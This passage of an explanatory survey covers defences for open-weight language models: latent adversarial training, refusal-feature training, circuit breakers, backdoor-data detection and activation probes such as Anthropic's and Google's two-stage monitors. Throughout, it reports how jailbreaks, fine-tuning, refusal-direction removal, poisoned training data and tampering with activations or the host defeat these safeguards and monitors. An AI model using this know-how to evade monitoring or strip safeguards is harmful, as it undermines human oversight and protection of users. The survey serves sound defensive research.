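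Independent comparisons have mostly been discouraging. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests for open-weight models, found that defences added during safety training largely failed. The most damaging attacks usually combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks. *TamperBench* also notes that researchers often claim resistance to thousands of steps, but the best defences last only several hundred in independent tests.

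Some attacks don't use fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used simple, well-known methods against models with defences against fine-tuning. On three sets of harmful requests, attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The models already contained the information needed to answer, so the attackers didn't have to train them.

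*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people running their own models can manipulate prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than they would need to edit the weights. If so, better protection for the weights would need to come with better protection for activations, or attackers could manipulate those instead.

### What would show that protection lasts

In a convincing test, the testers would state how much computing time and training data the attacker has, and how many attempts are allowed. They would design attacks for the particular defence, varying the learning rate, the training software and the order of the examples, and trying both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They would also rescale the weights before attacking, since this takes little compute and can speed up learning. They would report the most successful attack as well as the average.

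Fine-tuning on unrelated data would show whether the knowledge was still there. The testers should ask questions in several formats, including ones that require a written answer, and check that the model remains useful for harmless work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends testing other changes too, such as steering, pruning and merging with another model. It says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range.

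The result should include how long an attack takes on an otherwise similar model without the defence. If removing a safeguard takes 500 steps instead of 50, the defence has made the attack ten times longer, but 500 steps may still take little compute. A developer should also consider whether an attacker could download another model that already has the same dangerous abilities, because then even a strong safeguard would prevent little harm.

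Developers rarely publish results from even the basic version of such a test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, for which anyone has reported fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could achieve.

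## Does training on disturbed activations make a model robust?

Tamper-resistant training prepares a model for an attacker who fine-tunes its weights. Latent adversarial training (LAT) also uses a simulated attacker, but this one changes the model's activations. Circuit breakers, a related defence, change how a model represents harmful text so that it can't easily continue with a harmful answer.

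Developers describe both methods as making a model more robust, which could mean that it resists unusual prompts, direct writes to its activations or changes to its weights. A model that resists one of these may not resist the others. LAT writes to activations during training, but its usual purpose is to protect against unforeseen inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) explain in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that they weren't trying to stop an attacker with access to the activations.

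### The two steps of latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training is slow for language models because a program has to search for hostile prompts token by token. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead disturbs the model's activations, which are easier to search.

Suppose f is the part of the model that turns an input x into activations at some layer, and g is the part that turns those activations into an answer. If y is the right answer and d is the disturbance, LAT looks for weights θ that solve:

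min over θ of Σ [ max over d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + d), y) ]

As before, L is the loss, and Σ sums it over the training examples. The inner step, max, keeps the weights fixed and searches for the d that does the most harm. The outer step, min, adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well with that d in place. The program then searches for a new d, since the old one may no longer do much harm.

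The length of d cannot exceed ε. If the search produces a longer disturbance, the program shortens it to length ε without changing its direction. With ε = 1, for example, (0.9, 1.2) has length 1.5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).

In the earlier one-layer example, the model refuses if the first entry of h exceeds 1. Suppose a harmful prompt gives (2, 1) and a harmless one gives (0, 1). If ε is 0.5, the worst disturbance reduces the harmful prompt's first entry to 1.5, and the model still refuses. If ε is 1.5, that entry falls to 0.5 and the model answers. The outer step could correct this by, for example, raising the undisturbed entry from 2 to 3. But if ε is 2, the attacker can turn (2, 1) into exactly (0, 1), and g gives the same output for both prompts. The outer step must then move their activations further apart or make the model refuse some harmless prompts.

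A good bound is hard to choose in advance. A disturbance of length 6 is large if activations typically have length 10, but small if they have length 100. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a bound of 6.0 when it compared LAT with another defence, and ran 16 search steps for each disturbance. Casper and colleagues found no principled way to choose the bound. They kept the disturbed activations within the range of the undisturbed ones in the same batch, so that the search wouldn't move them to an irrelevant region.

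Many disturbed states don't correspond to any prompt that a user could type. Training on them may help by exposing hidden failures for which developers have no examples, but some of the effort may go into fixing failures that no real input could cause.

### Training without a particular failure in mind

Casper and colleagues used untargeted LAT, in which the disturbance only has to make the model's answer worse. They planted backdoors in three kinds of model, then trained them further on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random disturbances. For the language models, ordinary adversarial training disturbed the token embeddings rather than the text itself, because searching for adversarial text would have been too slow.

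The results were best for an image classifier. On 18 kinds of attack that the training hadn't included, LAT improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy on attacked ones 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. It had the same advantage at removing backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only a 1.5% advantage when the trigger was a natural feature of the image. For a text classifier that looked for descriptions of injuries, the advantage was about 1% for both attacks and backdoors.

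The third model, Llama-2-7B-chat, gave mixed results. LAT removed backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with another. In some configurations, all three methods made a backdoor more entrenched, even though the training data didn't include its trigger. Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, so their results provide little evidence about harmful requests.

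### Training against harmful answers

In targeted LAT, the simulated attacker tries to produce a particular kind of bad behaviour. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave each harmful request both a refusal and a harmful answer. The inner step looks for a disturbance that minimises:

L_attack = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

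The outer step adjusts the weights to minimise the opposite:

L_defence = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

The model computes both probabilities from the disturbed activations. Another term, computed without disturbance, preserves the model's answers to harmless requests. The researchers disturbed four layers, but only at the request's tokens, and combined this with disturbances to the token vectors.

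The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Refusal training uses the same kind of examples without disturbances.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling (the attacker starts the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
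| AutoPrompt (automated token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG (adversarial suffix) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The LAT model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for the original. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Untargeted LAT did about as well or slightly worse against most of these attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

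These rates depend heavily on which judge scores the answers. With a different automated judge, PAIR succeeded against the original model 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%. The ranking of the defences stayed broadly similar, so the table is better evidence that LAT helps than of how often an attack would succeed in practice.

Training with LAT took nine times as many passes through the model as refusal training alone. On Llama 2, R2D2, which trains on adversarial suffixes found by GCG, needed more than 700 times as many passes as LAT but outperformed LAT on only one measure.

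Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors from five Llama-2 models without knowing the triggers. They knew roughly what the backdoors did, and used general examples of harmful text in place of the models' own harmful answers. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores. When the trigger was present, one model's average score was −6.95. Ordinary preference training raised it to −1.27, and adding LAT raised it to 2.78. The result is promising because testers usually can't find a backdoor's trigger, but LAT would be less suitable for a backdoor whose effect was also unknown.

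### Training without the refusal direction

Searching for a harmful disturbance takes many passes through the model. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) skipped the search and removed the refusal direction, a disturbance that researchers already knew to be harmful.

They first checked whether prompt attacks have a similar effect by examining successful jailbreaks from four methods on three models. All four methods tended to move the activations away from refusal along this direction. When the researchers restored the refusal component to its usual level for harmful requests, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. This evidence is much broader than that of Arditi and colleagues, who had studied a single suffix on one small model, and it supports the view that different attacks act on the same representations.

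Their method, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse harmful requests with the refusal direction sometimes missing. If H is the activations and R is their refusal component, the loss is:

L = −p · log P(refusal | H − R) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | H) − log P(helpful answer | H_harmless)

The first term applies with probability p and trains the model to use other evidence that a request is harmful. The last term keeps the model helpful on harmless requests. The refusal direction changes as the weights change, so the program recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

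Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst possible disturbance. They compared it with 99 random vectors of the same length, and the refusal directions from the last few layers ranked close to the most harmful. This is a weak test because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to any direction that matters. A proper search might find a considerably more harmful disturbance.

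The table compares ReFAT on Llama-3-8B with the LAT model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

| Measure | Original | LAT | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of GCG | 27.1% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| Success of PAIR | 29.9% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| Success of human-written jailbreaks | 7.1% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Success of removing the refusal direction | 53.3% | 45.0% | 10.4% |
| Compliance with harmless requests that sound risky | 97.2% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
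| Forward and backward passes, relative to ordinary fine-tuning | None | 11 and 11 | 1.5 and 1 |

ReFAT used about a tenth as much compute as LAT and defended roughly as well against prompt attacks. On the other two models, it reduced the success rate of attacks that remove the refusal direction from 85.6% to 21.1% (Mistral-7B) and from 92.8% to 18.8% (Gemma-7B). Mistral's compliance with harmless requests fell by four points, the same drop as with ordinary refusal training.

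Some adversarial suffixes still worked, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or in slang. The harmless requests used to calculate the refusal direction were very different from these, and Yu and colleagues suggest using more varied requests.

### Circuit breakers

If an attacker gets a model past the opening words of a refusal, the model can still use the internal states that lead to a harmful answer. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tried to make those states unusable. Their main method, representation rerouting, is one of the defences that Che and colleagues later attacked. It doesn't simulate an attacker, so it isn't adversarial training in the usual sense.

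The method compares the activations of the model being trained, h_new, with those of a frozen copy, h_old. The rerouting term uses harmful text:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(h_new, h_old))

Here cos is the cosine similarity. Suppose the frozen copy represents a harmful text as (2, 1). If the new model represents it as (4, 2), the direction is the same and the loss is 1. If the new model represents it as (−1, 2), the two activations are at right angles and the loss is 0. An activation pointing in the opposite direction also gives a loss of 0, so this loss does not push activations beyond a right angle.

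The retain term uses harmless text and is simply the distance between the two activations:

L_retain = ‖h_new − h_old‖

The total loss is a weighted sum, L = c₁ · L_reroute + c₂ · L_retain. Training starts with all the weight on rerouting and gradually shifts half of it to retention.

A model that already refuses harmful requests rarely enters the harmful states that the researchers wanted to change, so they removed many of the requests from the training data and kept only the harmful answers. For Llama 3, they also added ordinary refusals to the harmless text so that the model would keep refusing normally.

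The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. The last two attacks in it write vectors directly into the model.

| Attack | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
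| Optimised token vectors | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering away from refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |

Training took 20 minutes on one data-centre GPU, and scores on tests of general ability fell by less than 1%. But the models refused more harmless requests. On 500 real requests to a chatbot, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. These figures count some garbled answers as refusals, because a model with circuit breakers may produce nonsense instead of refusing.

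Circuit breakers also worked on a model that accepts images, cutting the success rate of hostile pictures from 91.0% to 14.3%. In general, the protection was strongest against the kinds of harm that the training data covered. It can't be expected to stop a steering vector that makes the model promote a soft drink, because advertising isn't among the harmful answers the training targets.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

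Recent work has mostly tried to make LAT more efficient or broader. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) criticises LAT for needing more than 150,000 examples. It instead trains models on abstract character traits, and reports comparable robustness with a thousandth of the examples. It also says that LAT sometimes severely reduces a model's usefulness. "Severely" seems too strong for the Llama model in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, where LAT reduced the MMLU score from 65.9% to 63.8% and a conversation score from 7.24 to 6.54 out of 10.

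*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes how such training works. The inner step disturbs the activations to make the model agree with an undesirable statement from a personality test, and the outer step trains the model to disagree despite the disturbance. The training examples need not mention crimes or weapons.

Each training run can also use less compute. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes an alternative to training all the weights that saves compute in both the attack and the defence.

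Targeted LAT may miss failures that don't resemble the harmful answers chosen as targets. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, from October 2026, needs no such targets and reports protection against a broader range of behaviour without making the model less useful. All of these results come from the methods' own developers, and earlier defences with similar claims often failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically against them.

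### Resistance to unusual prompts

The evidence that LAT and circuit breakers make a model robust is strongest for automated prompt attacks, including many that the developers didn't use in training. It is much weaker for attacks by people who can hold a conversation with the model.

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, hired experienced testers to attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. These included a LAT model, a model with circuit breakers, and Cygnet, a closed model from Zou and colleagues that combines circuit breakers with other methods. For each of 240 harmful tasks, up to three testers each had 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window.

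On the three open models, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. They succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks against Cygnet, which had withstood every text attack in its developers' tests. Successful attacks took an average of 13.9 minutes against circuit breakers and 17.3 minutes against LAT. More than 90% of the successful attacks needed several turns of conversation, whereas Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single turns.

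The human testers had several attempts and more freedom than the automated programs, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. But Cygnet did better than ordinary circuit breakers against the programs and worse against the testers, so a developer can't use automated results alone to decide which model is safer.

Automated attacks can also improve when someone adapts them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including circuit breakers. They chose the most promising kind of attack for each defence and gave it a lot of computing power. None of the defences proved robust. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly found rates near zero.

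LAT and circuit breakers therefore make jailbreaks harder to find, which may stop a casual user or an unmodified attack program but doesn't reliably stop someone who has time to study the defended model.

### Resistance to direct writes

Although LAT trains a model on disturbed activations, it did not make the model particularly good at resisting activation tampering. Removing the refusal direction still worked 45.0% of the time on the LAT model, compared with 53.3% on the original. One possible reason is that LAT disturbs a few layers by a limited amount, while this attack acts on every layer.

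ReFAT did much better, with an attack success rate of 10.4%, but Yu and colleagues tested it only against the removal of a direction, the same operation they used in training. An attacker could try another of the directions that control refusal. ReFAT might still help against the poisoned steering vectors that Aidakhmetov and colleagues built, because those also suppress refusal.

Circuit breakers looked strong against direct writes in the original tests. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) repeated the attack on the token vectors with a few simple changes, which raised the success rate from 15.7% to 57.2% on Mistral and from 9.6% to 51.7% on Llama. When the attack produced up to 20 answers per request and counted as a success if any of them was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both models.

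The same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary chat models, so the circuit breakers provided no measurable protection against an attack this strong. Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack unrealistically strong for a closed model, whose users can send only text. It is realistic for an open model that someone runs on their own computer.

The evidence on direct writes supports the claim that training can protect a model against particular, known changes to its activations. It doesn't show that a model can withstand an attacker who is free to search for the most harmful change.

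### Resistance to changed weights

The formula for LAT has a maximum over disturbances d but not over changes to the weights, so there is no strong reason to expect it to protect against fine-tuning. The two kinds of attack overlap somewhat, because changing a layer's bias acts like adding a constant steering vector. If that vector is within the bound and the training disturbed the same layer, LAT has trained the model against something similar. ReFAT should likewise help against a weight edit that removes the refusal direction. But an attacker who fine-tunes a model isn't limited to these kinds of edits.

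Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on models that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge. They fine-tuned each model on two examples, repeated up to 20 times. Fine-tuning closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model's score and the original model's without latent adversarial training (LAT), and 59.9% with it. In one case, accuracy on biology after the attack was 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it. LAT made the knowledge somewhat harder to recover, but two examples is close to the smallest possible fine-tuning attack.

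Circuit breakers did no better in the tests described earlier. Che and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues undid the defence by fine-tuning. A developer who releases a model's weights should therefore not count on either method to keep its safeguards in place.

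## Can monitoring of activations detect an attack?

A developer who can't make a model robust to attacks may still be able to detect them. Most attacks change the model's activations, so the developer can check the activations for signs of an attack, either when screening the training data or while users are sending requests.

### Poisoned examples in the training data

A model with a backdoor may give two images the same label for different reasons. For example, an attacker might add pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and label them as speed limit signs. The trained model recognises a real speed limit sign by its own features, but recognises the poisoned signs by the features of a stop sign plus the sticker. This difference might be visible in the activations, even though it isn't in the labels.

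*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for suspect training data. The developer trains a model on the data and records the last hidden layer's activations for every example. For each label, a program compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and splits the examples into two groups by how similar their activations are.

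The program finds two groups even in clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The groups' relative size is one clue. Clean labels split between 50/50 and 70/30, while labels with 15% poisoned examples mostly split 85/15. But a traffic sign label with 30% poisoned examples split 71/29, close to the most uneven clean labels. A slower check worked better. The researchers trained a new model without one of the groups, then used it to classify that group. If most of the predictions differed from the group's labels, the group was probably poisoned.

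On handwritten digits, with 10% of each label poisoned, grouping the activations was 99.97% accurate, while grouping the raw images was only 58.6% accurate. The method made no mistakes on the traffic signs, or on film reviews in which a nonsense word marked the poisoned examples.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, gave each example a score instead:

score(x) = ((R(x) − mean) · v)²

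Here R(x) is the activation for example x at a late layer, the mean covers all examples with the same label as x, and v is the direction in which their activations vary most. Suppose four clean images have the activations (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, −1), and a poisoned image with the same label has (5, 0). The mean is (1, 0). The activations vary most in their first entry, so v is (1, 0). Each clean image scores 1 and the poisoned image scores 16.

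The developer removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the model. The developer must first guess how many poisoned images there could be, because the method removes one and a half times that number from every label. With a guess of 250, it discards 375 images per label, and nearly all of them are clean if the attacker poisoned only one label. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed at 92–93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos with 5,000 per label. In most tests, the method left few or none of the 250 or 500 poisoned images. In the worst case 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%.

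Tran and colleagues also proved that the method works if the poisoned and clean groups are far enough apart:

(distance between the two means)² ≥ 6s²/ε

The share of poisoned examples is ε, and s limits how widely either group spreads in any direction. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the means must be about 11 times s apart, and if only 1% are poisoned, about 24 times. The method may work at smaller distances, but a small amount of poison is harder to find and can be enough for an attack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of computer code, reports attacks that always succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned.

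Both methods depend on poisoned examples having unusual activations, which some later backdoors didn't produce. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures with the advantage of knowing which label contained the poison. For most pairs of labels, the method still found none of the 100 poisoned images among 800, though for one pair it found almost half.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, may not separate the two groups well. However, Tran and colleagues removed most of the images with one-pixel triggers in their own tests, so a subtle trigger doesn't always hide an attack. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) studied a harder case, patterns that act as triggers in models nobody had poisoned. Activation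 clustering couldn't distinguish sets of images with these triggers from clean sets, and it rated many of the clean sets as more suspicious.

### Reading activations with a probe

Once a model is in use, a monitor has to judge each request as it arrives. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the activation. It learns the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, so p estimates the probability that the request is harmful. If p is above a chosen threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

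For example, let w = (2, 0) and b = −3. The activation (2, 1) gives a sum of 1, so p is about 0.73. The activation (0.5, 1) gives a sum of −2, so p is about 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, only (2, 1) raises an alarm.

These are the activations from the earlier one-layer example, before and after an attacker altered the prompt to avoid a refusal. The probe reads the same entry that the model uses to refuse, so it misses the altered prompt. A probe trained to detect harmfulness instead might still catch it.

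Probes add little computation because the model has already computed the activations. The Anthropic study *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

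### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with low error rates can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a probe flags 90% of attacks and 0.1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and about 1,000 harmless requests, so only about 8% of its alarms would be real.

If the company blocked every flagged request, it would turn away 11 harmless users for every attacker. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks. The company could instead send the flagged requests to a slower, more accurate check. Suppose this check recognises 90% of the attacks among them and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests as attacks.

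| Stage | Attacks | Harmless requests | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the probe | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The second check examines only about one request in 900, so it can cost hundreds of times as much per request as the probe without making up most of the total monitoring cost.

The probe can also be much less strict when a second check follows it. Suppose a lower threshold raises detection to 99% but flags 5.5% of harmless requests, so the probe passes on 99 attacks and about 55,000 harmless requests. If the second check detects 95% of those attacks and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the harmless requests, 94 attacks and 55 false alarms remain. The system catches more attacks than the original probe did alone, and 63% of its alarms are real. However, the second check has to examine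 about 50 times as many requests as it would with the original threshold.

These calculations assume that the second check's errors are independent of the probe's. But if the probe wrongly flags a harmless chemistry question, the second check may well wrongly confirm it. If the check in the table wrongly confirmed 20% of the flagged harmless requests instead of 1%, only 29% of the final alarms would be real.

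### Anthropic's two-stage monitor

Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage monitor to stop Claude, Anthropic's chat model, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A probe reads the model's activations while it writes. If the probe's score is too high, a separate classifier reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two results:

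final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the mistakes made by the probe and the classifier were more independent of each other than those made by two separate classifiers. The base-rate calculation requires this independence. Combining the probe and the classifier also worked better than using either alone.

The probe was difficult to train because each example had one label for the whole conversation, while the probe had to judge every token. Two conversations can begin with the same harmless question and only later diverge, one of them into a request for a weapon. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight in the training loss:

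weight of t = e^(score at t) / (sum of e^(score) over all positions)

If a conversation had just two positions, with scores of −3 and 3, their weights would be about 0.2% and 99.8%. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. The probe missed about 1.4% of the recorded jailbreaks when it read all the layers, and it did worse when it read fewer.

The table compares the finished system with three systems without probes. Costs in the second column are relative to the previous system, which is set at 100. A serious vulnerability is a jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

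| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system, checking input and output separately | 100 | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is the clearest result. The difference in vulnerabilities is less certain, because testers found only one vulnerability in the last system and two in the system that reads the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues also emphasise a fall in refusals to 0.05% of requests, from 0.38% in an earlier publication. In their own comparison, the previous system refused only 0.073%, and two of the systems without probes refused fewer requests than the new one.

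The 0.05% figure comes from a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier. The researchers don't report how many of the flagged requests were attacks. If one request in 10,000 was an attack, at most a fifth of the flags could have been correct.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because security professionals ask very similar questions for good reasons. The probes read only the user's input, so they can't detect when an answer turns harmful.

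Long prompts caused the biggest problem. A simple linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage. If 10 consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94 and the prompt looks harmless. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over windows of ten tokens and used the highest result, which would be 5 in this example. Their probe also learned how much weight to give each token in a window.

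The table shows error rates for a simple averaging probe, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they prompted to act as a monitor.

| Error | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
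| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |

The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. Training a probe on long prompts as well gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

In the main table of Kramár and colleagues' paper, one version of their probe has an overall error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for the language model Flash, although they say at one point that this version outperformed all the language models. The overall error counts false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, so a company with different priorities might rank the monitors differently.

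Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% is high when attacks are rare. With one attack in 10,000 requests, only about 1% of the selected probe's alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore also combined the probe with Flash, but differently from Anthropic's system. They used the probe's result when its score was very high or very low, and sent only the cases in between to Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash produced fewer errors than using either monitor alone. They also report that a combination costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash could outperform it, although the uncertainty in these comparisons was large. Google has used the findings to add probes to public versions of Gemini.

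### GAVEL's readable rules

When an ordinary probe raises an alarm, a security team may learn, for example, that a request scored 0.93 for "cybercrime", but not why. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by detecting narrower concepts and combining them into rules that people can read. They took the idea from computer security, where teams share rules for recognising malicious files and network traffic.

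GAVEL uses 23 concepts, which the researchers call cognitive elements. Examples include making a threat, building trust and discussing payment tools. To collect activations for a concept, they gave the model short texts that expressed it and asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the concept. They then trained a small network to estimate, for each token, which concepts were present. The rule for phishing is:

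create content AND (tell someone to click OR tell someone to provide something OR personal information)

The parts of a rule can occur anywhere in the conversation. When a conversation matches the rule, the system can show which tokens triggered each part. A company can also change a rule without retraining the network, as long as the rule uses existing concepts.

The rule for phishing also seems to fit an honest newsletter that asks readers to click on a link. The researchers tested for this kind of mistake with 500 harmless conversations on related subjects for each of nine types of misuse. In the main results, GAVEL's false alarm rate was between 0% and 2%, and its average accuracy was 96% when harmful and harmless conversations counted equally. A classifier trained on whole categories of misuse had an average false alarm rate of 7%. However, an appendix lists GAVEL's false alarm rate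 as 9% for racism and 14% for online shopping scams, while the main table lists both as zero.

Ordinary conversations were a harder test for GAVEL, which raised false alarms on 0.8% of those in one public collection and 8.8% in another. Its many rules may be part of the reason, because matching any one of them triggers an alarm. Nine independent rules, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, would together flag 8.6% of harmless conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 was an attack and GAVEL detected 90% of attacks, then at a false alarm rate of 8.8% only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

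GAVEL added less than 1% to the time needed to produce each token. It detected 86–98% of the misuse in tests in Spanish and Mandarin, although the researchers had collected the activations with English texts. In a test where a model inserted self-promotion into medical advice, GAVEL detected 73% of cases, compared with 24% for GPT-4 reading the text. A monitor like this might detect the kind of harm caused by the brand-promoting steering plugin, but nobody has tried it on the plugin.

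Language models wrote both the misuse conversations and the related harmless ones, so real attackers' conversations may look different. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*, a news brief on GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, describes GAVEL as still a research project.

### What a monitor has to trust

Monitoring relies on the assumption that the activations come from the model the monitor was built for and that nobody has changed them. This is reasonable when the attacker can only send prompts, because the company's own weights and software turn those prompts into activations, which the attacker can't choose freely. Monitors are therefore best suited to attacks made through the input. They can still fail against these attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive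 attacks.

A probe relies on activations keeping the meaning they had when it was trained. This assumption is weaker when the attacker can change the weights, because training can change what activations mean. Even well-intentioned training can cause this problem. For example, circuit breakers are designed to change the model's internal states for harmful text, so a probe trained earlier might no longer recognise them. An attacker who trains the model could deliberately look for changes that mislead the probe.

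Chen and colleagues, who proposed activation clustering, and Tran and colleagues, who proposed spectral signatures, both assume that the attacker can alter the training data but doesn't train the model. This assumption fits a company that collects data from the internet and trains its own classifier, but not one that downloads a finished model, because the supplier may have planted a backdoor during training and the company may never see the training data.

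An attacker who uses the activation route may be able to change the numbers that the monitor reads. In the one-layer example, adding the vector (−2, 0) to (2, 1) gives (0, 1), and the probe's estimate falls from 0.73 to 0.05. If the probe reads the activation before the software adds the vector, its estimate stays at 0.73 and it raises an alarm. A probe at an earlier layer might therefore help a user who has loaded a hostile steering file, because a harmful request would still look harmful there. It wouldn't reveal the brand-promoting plugin, since a question about soft drinks is harmless at every layer before the plugin acts. Scrubbing, the defence that Yan and colleagues proposed for such plugins, looks for unusual changes to the activations instead.

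Some tampering produces no unusual activations. BlockJack, for example, gave the model genuine cached states from another user's request, so a probe for harmful content would not be expected to flag them.

An attacker who controls the host can switch off the monitor or replace its results, without needing to fool it. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave the monitor out. A company that relies on a monitor therefore also has to protect the monitor's weights, its threshold and the code that acts on its alarms.
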